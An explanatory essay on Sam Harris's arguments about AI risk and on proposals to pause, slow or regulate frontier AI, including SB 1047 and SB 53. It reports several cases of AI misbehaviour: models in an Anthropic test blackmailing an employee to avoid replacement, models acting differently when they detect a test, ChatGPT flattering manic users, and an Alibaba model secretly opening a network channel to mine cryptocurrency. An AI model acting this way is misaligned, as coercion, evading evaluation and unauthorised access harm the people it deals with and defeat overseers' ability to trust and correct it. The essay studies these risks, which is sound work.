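# Sam Harris on pausing, regulating and slowing frontier AI

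## Harris's reasons for worry and the proposals to slow AI

Sam Harris, an American author and host of the podcast *Making Sense*, has argued since 2016 that people could build AI they cannot control. He has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, according to the biography on his podcast feed (2026), and he became known for *The End of Faith*, a critique of religion that won a PEN Award in 2005. In episode 434, *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), released on 16 September 2025, he told Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, that Yudkowsky was among the first people to make him worry about it. In his June 2016 TEDSummit talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), Harris argued that machines will overtake human intelligence and that the slightest divergence between their goals and ours could then destroy us.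 He admitted that he had no solution to offer beyond more thought and something like a Manhattan Project on how to avoid an arms race and build the machines to serve human interests.

Harris claims no inside knowledge of AI. In *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), episode 469 of *Making Sense*, released on 10 April 2026, he spoke with Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. (Here "Harris" alone always means Sam.) Harris said that he did not consider himself especially close to the technology's intellectual underpinnings and was "just a consumer of the news on some level", according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). His case therefore rests on a general argument about intelligence and depends very little on how any company trains its models. That has helped it hold up over time, but it also means that the argument provides no probability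 or date. In the 2016 talk, Harris dismissed the question of timing as a "non sequitur", arguing that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task) safely.

### Two levels of risk

Harris distinguished "two levels of risk" in *Is AI aligned with our human interests?* (2025), an interview that the media company Big Think put in its podcast feed on 9 May 2025. This distinction organizes most of his remarks. The first risk is that people with bad intentions, or merely unwise ones, may do harm with AI, whether it is a narrow tool or far more general. The second is the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making a powerful AI pursue, and keep pursuing, what people want. This danger remains even if everyone involved means well, because the system may come to act on goals its makers did not intend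 and cannot correct.

He had made much the same distinction earlier, in an interview on *The Diary of a CEO* between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Singju Post's transcript of the interview contains his most concrete examples of misuse. He imagined a teenager asking a model for a thousand fake journal articles, each with 150 citations, on why mRNA vaccines cause cancer. He also imagined someone ordering ten thousand documentaries denying the Holocaust, with archival footage. He feared that people would be unable to tell what was real and would have to "declare bankruptcy with respect to the internet".

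Whether misuse or misalignment worries Harris more depends on the time frame. He said on *The Diary of a CEO* that misuse could make life unlivable before superintelligence arrives, but he told Big Think that alignment was "probably" the deeper problem. A government can fight misuse without stopping development, by controlling who gets access to a model and punishing those who abuse it. Those measures don't help much if the system is dangerous even in the hands of its own careful developers, and the policy questions are then whether to build it and how fast.

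### Why he expects machines to outclass us

Harris's argument about alignment begins with the claim that intelligence is information processing in a physical system and does not require biology. Brains are made of atoms and can think flexibly across many subjects, so other arrangements of atoms should be able to do so too. A pocket calculator is already better at arithmetic than any human.

Next he assumes that progress will continue. It need not be exponential, or even quick, since any steady improvement will eventually produce machines smarter than humans. He also thinks the incentives guarantee progress. On *The Diary of a CEO* he said that even a three percent gain in machine intelligence would pay for itself. In the 2016 talk he listed events that could stop progress for good: a nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid impact and, as a joke, Justin Bieber becoming president. The list omits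 a political decision to stop, which advocates of a pause have since asked for.

The talk had one further premise, that humans are not at or near the peak of possible intelligence. If all the premises hold, machines will become more intelligent than us. Harris adds that they will not stop at our level first. Nobody would give a general-purpose AI a worse calculator than the one in a phone, so a system that combined all the separate skills would be superhuman from its first day. He told Big Think that human-level AI is therefore "a mirage".

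Events have supported Harris's premise about progress. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and that the company said it had built an "automated research intern". The research intern matters more for Harris's argument, because his greatest fear is systems that improve themselves or design their successors.

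He also argues that speed alone would be reason to worry, even if the machines were no smarter than we are. In the Big Think interview, he asked listeners to imagine an AI equal to the ten smartest people together in a room, but working a billion times faster. For every second you paused to think, it would do roughly 32 years of thinking. Harris asked what a conversation with such people would be like.

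Harris's numbers vary. In 2016 he used a factor of a million, based on the speed of electronic circuits compared with biochemical ones, and calculated that a machine would do 20,000 years of work in a week. On *The Diary of a CEO* he kept the million but gave 20,000 years as the equivalent of two weeks, which is about half the correct figure. In episode 469 he said that a mind a million times faster would have the equivalent of two weeks to prepare each reply. He offers no basis for the billion, and the example doesn't need one. But thinking faster does not make a drug trial finish or a crop grow any sooner, so 32 years of thought is not 32 years of scientific progress. The example is a better argument about oversight, because people cannot supervise or bargain with a mind that has decades to plan between two of their sentences.

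### Why a smarter machine might be a dangerous one

So far Harris has argued only that machines will be more capable than people. His case that this is dangerous relies on what he calls an intuition, that a relationship between two unequal minds is "inherently dangerous for the dumber party". On *The Diary of a CEO* he illustrated it by supposing that dogs had invented humans to look after them. This would have worked out well for the dogs for about 10,000 years. But if a virus that killed 90 percent of the people it infected began jumping from dogs to humans, we might well kill every dog to save our children, and the dogs would never know why.

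One objection to the dog analogy is that we will design the machines, whereas dogs did not design us. Harris grants that the analogy is fanciful and turns to evolution, which did "code" us to survive and reproduce. Yet people choose to have no children, and men don't line up to donate sperm. He concludes that a creature's origin does not bind it to its original program, least of all if it can rewrite that program. This analogy is stronger, but engineers, unlike evolution, can look at their results and correct them. How reassuring that is depends on how well they can do it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reported.

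Some people Harris has talked to believe that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be a good one, having left human selfishness behind. He calls this "quite a gamble". He says there must be a vast number of possible minds beyond the human level, and more ways to build one that is indifferent to human well-being than one that cares about it. This argument would be decisive if developers picked a mind at random, but they train for particular behavior. The dispute is over how reliably that training works, which counting possible minds cannot settle.

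In episode 469 Tristan Harris described an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which a model read a fictional company's emails, learned that it was about to be replaced, and blackmailed an employee. He said that models from other developers did the same between 79 and 96 percent of the time. He added that Anthropic has since used training to make the behavior much less common, but that newer models can often tell when they are being tested and change their behavior accordingly. Sam Harris found this "genuinely sinister". He thought anyone who took the word "intelligence" seriously should have expected deception and manipulation. A staged test cannot show how often models would do such things in ordinary use, and if models behave differently when they recognize a test, good results are also weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

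### What alignment would leave unsolved

Harris thinks AI would cause problems even if the alignment problem were solved. In episode 469 he asked listeners to suppose that the first superintelligence is "just perfectly aligned" and does exactly what people want. Because intelligence is the basis of everything else people do, he argued, it would still permanently replace most human work, just as computers have surpassed the best human chess players. He named some exceptions where audiences care that a human is performing, such as novels, Shakespeare on stage and the NBA, and guessed that they make up one percent of employment. He expected unemployment and a concentration of wealth that would be "politically unsustainable".

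Harris had already warned in 2016 that a perfectly safe design could leave "a few trillionaires" on the covers of business magazines while the rest of the world starved. His guest in episode 469 extended this concern with the "intelligence curse", which comes from an essay Harris had also read. The idea is that a government that draws its revenue from AI, as some do from oil, has little reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. A pause spent on safety research would not fix these problems. Harris's 2016 remedy was a willingness to put the new wealth immediately at the service of all humanity, which is a matter of politics and taxation.

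### Four different policies

"Slowing AI down" can mean any of four policies, and Harris has taken a view on each. All four concern frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the development of their successors.

A pause is a halt in training more powerful models, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. People could keep using existing models. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argued for a conditional pause in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A ban goes further than either kind of pause. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), the US senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and, separately, a permanent ban on superintelligence.

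In a slowdown, development continues at a reduced pace, whether by a company's choice, by law or by agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "pacing" does not mean stopping. Progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be, because companies would spend time and money on monitoring and on proving their systems safe. Journalists blur the distinction between a pause and a slowdown. When Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk all called for restraint in September 2026, Reuters used the word "pause" in a story that ran as BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). The Associated Press's word, "slowdown", in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), is closer to what Altman and Amodei proposed.

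One country's regulations bind only developers subject to its laws. They can require safety tests, outside audits or accident reports without limiting how fast developers move. An international agreement would commit several governments to common limits, and they would need a way to check on one another. Such an agreement is the usual answer to a coordination problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but nobody can safely hold back alone. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said they were in that position. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

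Someone can consistently favor one of these proposals and reject another. Altman supports national safety requirements and a slower pace but not a halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". That is an objection to the US stopping alone, and it is compatible with both domestic safety tests and a treaty. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the labs with office badges and company laptops, government regulation, and eventually coordination with authoritarian states. Harris told Big Think both that the West needs to win the arms race and that the real solution is enough global cooperation to end it.

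### The main proposals, 2023–2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the pause letter, asking for a halt of at least six months in training models stronger than GPT-4.
- May 2023: Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, a bill requiring safety testing of the largest models, and the governor vetoes it.
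- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
- July 2026: Employees of frontier AI companies ask for the means to pace automated AI research, in *Pacing the Frontier*.
- August 2026: Sanders writes to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asking them to pause, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, reported.
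- 3 September 2026: Sanders announces a bill for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls on AI companies to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026); Altman and Musk also call for restraint that weekend.
- 16 November 2026: Patel publishes the interview in which Christiano argues for a pause until labs are secure.
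- About 1 December 2026: Sanders calls AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and urges Congress to pass the pause and the ban, as Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported.

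## Should development stop, or the companies slow down?

The pause letter of March 2023 asked for less than the headlines suggested. Kahn's Fortune article, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), ran under a headline about a six-month "ban". The halt covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), which the organizers published two days later. Other research could go on, and companies could keep selling their existing systems. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Critics doubted that anyone could enforce a pause, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

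### What Harris signed

Harris did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, which lists him as an author and neuroscientist. His signature shows that he wants the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority, but not that he wants a pause, because the statement doesn't specify how to reduce the risk. Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also signed it and kept developing AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed both this statement and the pause letter, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported.

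It is unconfirmed whether Harris signed the pause letter or the October 2025 call for a prohibition. The pause could have ended after six months, while the prohibition has no end date and would stay in force until both scientists and the public were satisfied, according to the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 71,000 people have signed the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

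Harris is also not known to have commented on the pause letter in his interviews and episodes from 2023. He may have discussed it in the subscriber-only half of an episode, or he may never have mentioned it, so his opinion of it is unknown.

### Would he stop AI if he could?

In *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, an episode of The Diary Of A CEO probably recorded in the summer of 2023, since it discusses Meta's Threads as a new product, host Steven Bartlett offered Harris a hypothetical button that would end the development of AI. Harris said he would "definitely pause it" until people understood the alignment problem. Bartlett then specified that the pause would be permanent and irreversible.

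Harris hesitated, asking whether we would keep the technology we already had and saying that aligned superhuman AI would bring "cornucopia upon cornucopia". But he decided he took the existential risk seriously enough to pause anyway. He thought we would lose less by pausing than it seems. Human intelligence is already general, though slow and limited in memory, so he was "reasonably confident" that researchers would eventually cure cancer without better AI, if a cure is possible. He also didn't think people need superhuman intelligence to avoid a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He thought they need to feel how untenable the present situation is and to have a less tribal politics.

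This goes much further than the pause letter. But Bartlett's button would stop everyone in every country at once, with no need for enforcement. Earlier in the same interview, Harris had said that in reality "there is no brake to pull", because intelligence is so valuable that people will go on pursuing it. So in 2023 he would have stopped AI if he could, but he thought nobody could.

Harris told Bartlett that he and others who worried about AI safety used to assume the labs would grow more careful as they got closer to their goal. The labs would keep their most powerful system off the internet and then have to decide whether to let it out. Someone might phone China at that point. Instead, developers connected their models to the internet and to millions of users, and other companies built businesses on top of them. Harris expected hospitals, airplanes and missile systems to depend on AI before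 long, and turning it off would then do too much damage. On his own podcast, Harris put this to the investor Marc Andreessen, who replied that you could turn off the internet, and Harris found it hard to believe he was serious.

### "Not talking about stopping"

Harris's clearest later statement is in episode 450 of Making Sense, *More From Sam*, released on 30 December 2025. His interviewer asked whether American companies had to stay somewhat unregulated to win the arms race. Harris replied that a morally sane and competent government would be forcing a global approach to the problem. He added, "I'm not talking about stopping development of AI", which he didn't think was "in the cards under any regime". He wanted a way out of the arms race.

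When Harris said that a halt wasn't "in the cards," he was predicting what governments would do. He did not say that the world would be worse off if development stopped. Later in the conversation he said that we need to be able to hit "the stop button" somehow, which suggests that he did not think stopping would be a mistake.

There is some evidence on the other side. In episode 450 he also called the upside of AI "very compelling". In episode 469, according to The Singju Post, he imagined the United States and China working out together how to "move the final yards into the end zone safely", which means completing development with more care. He may have been settling for what he thought possible. He plainly thinks a halt is infeasible, but he has not clearly said since the 2023 interview whether he would still want one.

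It is also unclear how much Harris was ruling out. "Stopping development of AI" could mean ending all work on AI or temporarily halting the training of the largest models. The pause letter asked only for a temporary halt, from a handful of companies. A government might manage that even if it could never stop the whole field. Harris stated his prediction without arguing for it or addressing this possibility.

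### The builders' own odds

Harris then gave his reason for alarm. He said that when the people closest to the technology are asked how likely it is to destroy us, nearly all of them give a terrifying answer, "maybe 20%". If the fears were overblown, he argued, someone like Altman would be expected to say that the labs had everything under control and that the risk was one in a million. Harris could think of only one prominent figure who still talked that way, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and he doubted that anyone making the decisions did.

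He compared this with the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of a nuclear weapon. Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists had considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. His interviewer thought they had put the chance at 10 percent. Harris corrected him: it was truly small, "one in 10,000 or something". He then asked what we would think of those scientists if they had believed it was 10 percent and gone ahead. He already finds it shocking that they went ahead believing there was any chance at all. With AI, he said, we are in "coin-toss land", or at least rolling a single die and canceling the future if it comes up six. (A six comes up about 17 percent of the time, so the die is the better match for his 20 percent.)

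These figures are loose estimates, and none comes from a calculation. In episode 469, Tristan Harris said that Altman would answer "between 10 and 20%", and Sam Harris immediately added "30%". Sam Harris accepts that nobody can know the real probability, but he is appalled that people who believe the odds are this bad carry on. His criticism holds even if their guesses are far too high, as long as they sincerely believe them. But people may give interviewers numbers they don't believe firmly enough to act on.

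Trinity also differs from AI in a way that matters for policy, because it was one test by one project and somebody could have called it off. AI has many developers, and no single training run is obviously the fatal one. Each company can tell itself that the danger will exist whether or not it takes part. Tristan Harris called this an "ethical off-ramp", because people who think AI is inevitable can build it without feeling responsible.

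The comparison seems to support a stronger conclusion than Harris draws. If a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would have been reason enough to cancel Trinity, a 20 percent chance should be reason enough to stop building AI. Harris instead asks for an end to the race. His belief that no government would order a halt explains why he doesn't campaign for one, but it doesn't make the odds acceptable. A better defense would be that 20 percent is the risk of a reckless race and that careful development could greatly reduce it. Harris doesn't make this argument explicitly, and two of his guests had already given him reasons to doubt it.

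### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They spoke to Harris in episode 434, in September 2025, as their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was coming out. Soares began his argument with how developers make AI systems, which he compared to growing an organism. A new model starts by guessing the next word of a text at random. An automatic procedure then adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, raising those that helped it toward the right word and lowering those that didn't. Engineers understand this procedure but not the model it produces.

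As a result, Soares said, they get behavior that nobody asked for. ChatGPT told people with signs of mania that their ideas were revolutionary, even after OpenAI had instructed it to flatter users less. A far more intelligent system with similarly strange aims would kill us as a side effect of pursuing them, much as people kill ants when they build a skyscraper. Yudkowsky added that good behavior in tests wouldn't be reassuring. Imperial China chose its officials partly by their essays on Confucian ethics, which selected candidates who knew what the examiners wanted to hear.

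The choice between a halt and a slowdown depends mostly on how much time they think is available. The institute spent years trying to solve alignment and concluded that the research was falling further behind AI's capabilities. Soares said it was unrealistic to think small changes to the world could get the problem solved in time. If he is right, a modest slowdown only postpones the disaster, and it makes no difference whether the people who build superintelligence are careful or well-meaning.

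Harris mostly asked questions. He raised the skeptics' view that a machine that never evolved would have no drive to survive. Soares answered that a robot sent to fetch coffee has to avoid being hit by a bus, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed. Harris also told Yudkowsky he was surprised that the labs had released their models so freely, after all the years Yudkowsky had spent on thought experiments about keeping an AI locked in a box. Yudkowsky said he had wanted an argument that would hold even if the companies were careful, but that in reality they "are just careless".

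Harris didn't dispute their central argument in the free half of the episode, but he didn't endorse their conclusion either. That half ends during a discussion of models misbehaving in tests, before anyone has proposed a remedy, so any reply he made to a call for a halt is available only to subscribers.

Harris's own reasoning brings him close to Yudkowsky and Soares's position. In episode 469 he said that if we haven't found the principle by which to align a superintelligence, the idea that we will do it by chance "seems far-fetched". That sounds a good deal worse than one in five, but he gave no figure of his own in any of these three episodes, though he quotes the builders' odds. If we can't rely on chance, slowing down helps only to the extent that alignment research catches up in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares think it won't without drastic change, and Harris hasn't estimated how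 likely it is.

The next episode of *Making Sense*, *Are the Dangers of AI Exaggerated?*, previewed a documentary series about this disagreement. According to an automated summary of the episode, the series divides people worried about AI into those who would make superintelligence illegal and "scouts", such as the philosopher William MacAskill, who think a halt is probably impossible and want society to prepare. Harris also compares AI development, according to the summary, to a tightrope walk that we are making carelessly. In episode 450, he agreed with the scouts at least about whether a halt is feasible.

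### Can the companies restrain themselves?

Even if no government will order a halt, the companies could choose to slow down. Harris has a low opinion of most of the people who would decide. In episode 450 he said it was terrifying to consider their "moral quality or lack thereof". In episode 469 he described some of them as "highly nonoptimal, in some cases even psychopathic". He recalled that Altman and Musk had once been "proper doomers", and said that the original aim of developing AI safely for humanity's benefit had given way to a "wanton reach for trillions of dollars". He thought many people in the industry had educated themselves on science fiction and a little Ayn Rand, and had ended up with a "very weird set of ethical weights". He said some of them can't decide whether it would be bad for robots to replace us.

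These are judgments of character, and he made some of them from a distance. Tristan Harris put more weight on the race itself. He said an executive coach to leaders at a major AI company had reported that even people at or near the top agree about the danger, then ask what they could possibly do. Better leaders would slow down if character is the main problem, but if competition is, they would face the same pressure as the present ones. Sam Harris uses both explanations, and in 2023 he attributed the labs' haste to incentives.

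Anthropic was his one partial exception. He said that, judging by its conduct up to then, it seemed to have "a slightly different ethic", though he noted that he had never met Amodei. His first reason was that Anthropic had pulled back from a Pentagon deal when it couldn't get the terms it wanted. His second was that it had just announced a model, Claude Mythos, that it considered too dangerous for general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software, and was giving it only to firms such as Microsoft that could study the problem. Tristan Harris agreed that Anthropic had been the safest of the companies, but objected that it kept releasing models despite the misaligned behavior it was finding in them.

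Withholding a model is real restraint, since the company loses sales, but it doesn't pause development. Anthropic had already trained Claude Mythos and could still train its successor. A self-improving system, which Harris fears most, could become dangerous inside a lab before anyone decided whether to release it.

Harris was most hopeful in that episode about how few people would have to change their minds. To solve the coordination problem, "at least in America", he thought you could count them on "one or at most two hands". A group that small could meet in one room and monitor one another. But by Harris's own account, most of them already believe that AI might destroy us, so warning them again wouldn't achieve much. They would need confidence that their rivals will slow down too, and he didn't sound as if he expected them to find it by themselves. He said a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl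 "might be the best-case scenario at this point", because it was hard to imagine what else would get everyone to negotiate.

Tristan Harris also directly raised the idea of a pause. He had heard from people at the labs that about 20 percent of Anthropic's staff would say to stop now and build nothing more. The figure is hearsay. Sam Harris did not say whether he agreed with those staff and talked instead about Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when their calendars reached the year 2000. He called it an "unhappy precedent" because level-headed people in tech had worried in public and then basically nothing happened. He thought optimists now dismiss warnings about AI because of that.

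Harris has made no known public statement on a pause since that episode, or on the employees' request of July 2026 or Sanders's bill. The calls for restraint from Altman, Amodei and Musk that September bear on his remark about one or two hands, because they are three of the roughly five people he had counted in the American race. If changing a few minds is enough, their companies can be expected to slow down now. If they don't, each was probably waiting for the others.

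## Government regulation and the charge that it protects big companies

If each company is waiting for the others to slow down, a law that binds all of them would remove the need to wait. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, opposed such laws in his widely read June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that the danger is imaginary and that rules against it would hand the market to a few established firms. He made the same argument to Harris that month in episode 324 of *Making Sense*.

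### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's charge about the market relies on an old comparison from economics. Two groups gained from the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. The "Baptists" sincerely believed drink was destroying society, and the "bootleggers" made fortunes selling illegal liquor. Andreessen wrote that the Baptists in the AI debate are people who truly fear a catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source models. The bootleggers get what they want because the Baptists supply the moral case for it. The result is regulatory capture, which Fortune (2023) described in its coverage of the essay as wealthy companies "designing rules only they could meet". Fortune (2023) also reported that Andreessen expanded on the comparison a month later on a podcast his firm sponsors.

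Andreessen's main example is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. Andreessen says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. But the law didn't necessarily cause that growth, since JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all agreed to take over struggling firms in 2008, two years before it passed.

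The comparison also fits some rules better than others. A license to build AI could keep newcomers out, but a halt on training models stronger than today's best would give everyone else time to catch up with the leader.

Andreessen thinks capture happens "even when the Baptists are right", so this charge doesn't depend on his view that the danger is imaginary. If the danger is imaginary, regulation that harms competition brings no safety benefit in return, but if it is real, a less competitive market may be worth accepting, and the task is to write rules that burden newcomers as little as possible. He proposed letting large companies and start-ups build as fast as they can, putting no barriers in front of open source, and having governments use AI to defend against criminals and terrorists.

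Andreessen also suspected many of the Baptists of being bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to warn about AI. His example of an activist group was Tristan Harris's Center for Humane Technology, whose podcast he linked to. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, replied that Andreessen himself gets richer the more AI succeeds. Since both sides have money at stake, their motives can't settle who is right. Sam Harris looks like a Baptist, because he sells podcast subscriptions and would gain nothing obvious from a licensing law. But that doesn't answer Andreessen's charge, because he expects the companies to use sincere reformers.

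### What Harris has answered

Harris has answered most of Andreessen's claims about the danger, though largely in other conversations. Andreessen wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. Harris thinks a system can have goals without being alive. In episode 469 he said that anyone building real intelligence should expect "the formation of instrumental goals that you can't foresee", according to The Singju Post. An instrumental goal is one a system adopts because it helps with something else, as when Soares's coffee robot avoids the bus. The two men disagreed about whether people would stay in control when they spoke in episode 324, where Andreessen made his remark about turning off the internet.

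Andreessen also called the fear unscientific and asked what testable hypothesis lay behind it. In episode 469, Tristan Harris described a relevant incident at the Chinese company Alibaba. He said security staff noticed a burst of unexplained network activity and traced it to a model still in training, which had set up a secret channel to the outside world and begun mining cryptocurrency without being asked. If his account is right, it counts against the claim that software cannot pursue aims its makers never gave it, though it falls far short of showing that AI will kill anyone.

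Sam Harris predicted the optimists would say that the developers had caught the problem and would solve it, and that ultimately "we can use AI to play whack-a-mole against AI". This is close to Andreessen's plan for defensive AI. Harris then recalled an estimate from the documentary *The AI Doc* that about 20,000 people are working on human-level AI and about 200 on making it safe.

Andreessen likened people who fear AI to California's cults. Harris acknowledged in the same episode that many see "doomerism" as "an anti-technology cult". He suggested avoiding that perception by focusing on the job losses and misinformation that even a perfectly aligned AI would bring, and complained that there are no regulations to prevent these harms.

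Andreessen argued in 2023 that we need no new laws because every bad use of AI he had heard of was already a crime. Robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are crimes, but replacing your employees with software is legal, and publishing falsehoods often is too. Harris has the stronger argument here, but the remedies for these harms would be taxes, welfare and rules for media platforms, rather than restrictions on training more powerful models.

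Harris is not known to have directly answered the charge that regulation protects big companies. Regulatory capture is a listed topic of episode 332 of his podcast, *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (28 August 2023), a conversation with DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The subject doesn't come up in the free half, so any view Harris gave on it there is available only to subscribers.

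Harris's other opinions give reasons both for and against a market with only a few developers. He hopes that a handful of people could solve the coordination problem in America, which would be easier in such a market because each new start-up adds someone who has to agree. But he has warned since 2016 that AI could enrich a few people enormously while others starve, and a protected cartel would make that more likely.

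### What SB 1047 would have required

Harris discussed California's SB 1047 in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, episode 379, released on 12 August 2024. His guests were Yoshua Bengio and Scott Wiener, the state senator who had introduced the bill.

The bill applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication), using computing power that cost more than $100 million. A year earlier, in episode 332, Suleyman told Harris that his company's most advanced models had taken about 10^25 operations, and that the computing power behind the leading models had grown roughly tenfold every year for a decade. The bill's threshold for operations was therefore about one year's growth above his company's models.

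Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have to test whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors would check the developer every year, and employees who reported dangers would have legal protection.

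California's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. Later in August, the legislature narrowed this power so that the state could seek penalties only if a violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat. For other violations, the state could ask a court to order the company to comply.

### The questions Harris asked

Harris said the bill would be important if it passed, but he put the investors' fears to his guests in their strongest form and pressed them on how much the testing would cost. They guessed 2 to 3 percent of a developer's budget, or $2 million to $3 million for a $100 million model.

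This was a guess by two supporters of the bill, but it matters for the charge that regulation protects big companies. Compliance protects them when it costs every company about the same, because a small company then pays a larger share of its budget. A cost that rises with the size of the project doesn't give the largest companies that advantage. Even a flat $3 million testing cost would hardly deter a company that could spend $100 million on a single model.

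Harris also asked who would pay if a model blacked out half of America. Under the bill, the developer could be liable if it had failed to take reasonable care. But few companies could pay for a disaster of that size, and liability gives a company no added reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. The threat of liability is weakest against the outcome Harris fears most, since nobody would be left to sue. Someone with his worries should care more about the testing and the ability to shut a model down, which apply before anything goes wrong.

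### Start-ups and open models

Wiener told the investors that start-ups fall below the threshold. This is convincing as far as direct costs go. Andreessen charges that rules insulate big companies from small ones, but these rules would have applied only to developers with at least $100 million to spend on one model.

The bill could also have hurt start-ups more indirectly. Many of them adapt an open model instead of training a large one themselves. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and modify it. If Meta feared lawsuits over what strangers did with its models, it might stop publishing them. Start-ups would then have to rent models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, so the law would have strengthened the biggest companies even without regulating small ones.

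In 2024 that was still a worry about the future. Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, a little over a third of the threshold. The bill also made some allowance for open models. Its shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model and used enough computing power became responsible for the new version.

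These concessions made the bill less useful against the danger Harris describes, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. He had raised this problem with Suleyman in 2023, asking whether containment was "even a dream at this point" when open-source versions of the next best models already existed. Suleyman, who defined containment as the ability to limit or close down a technology at any stage, said it was definitely not too late. He welcomed open models for now because outsiders could examine them. But he thought the spread of such models would be "a different question" if computing power kept growing for another three to five generations.

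Suleyman also gave a reason to doubt any fixed threshold. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, another word for weights, when OpenAI launched it in 2020. Three years later, he said, developers could get broadly the same abilities from a model with 2 billion, which was far cheaper to train and run. If the models needed for dangerous abilities shrink in the same way, a model above the threshold for government-mandated tests could be matched a few years later by one below it. A legislature can lower the threshold, but the law will then start to cover the small companies that Wiener said were exempt.

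### The veto and the law of 2025

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This was almost the reverse of Andreessen's complaint, because Newsom saw the exemption that protected start-ups as a flaw in the bill.

The large companies didn't behave as if SB 1047 would protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did Andreessen's firm. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company may oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals even more, so this opposition doesn't prove that the bill would have left competition unharmed. But it does make it hard to argue that the large companies designed the bill for their own benefit.

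In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who speak up about catastrophic dangers. It doesn't require a way to shut a model down, and it leaves out the rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Companies still make most of the decisions about how to manage the risks.

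The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed the first bill and supported the second. He changed his position after seeing what the new "reasoning" models could do, according to a summary of his interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Ball still worries that governments will regulate too early. They might focus on rogue AI when the real problem is the concentration of power, or set up agencies that the AI industry then captures. He would also rather regulate companies than models that exceed a computing threshold, and SB 53's revenue test partly does that. His capture argument is more moderate than Andreessen's, because he takes the risk of capture seriously and still supports a law.

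Harris is not known to have commented on the veto or on SB 53.

### Has he backed any other rule?

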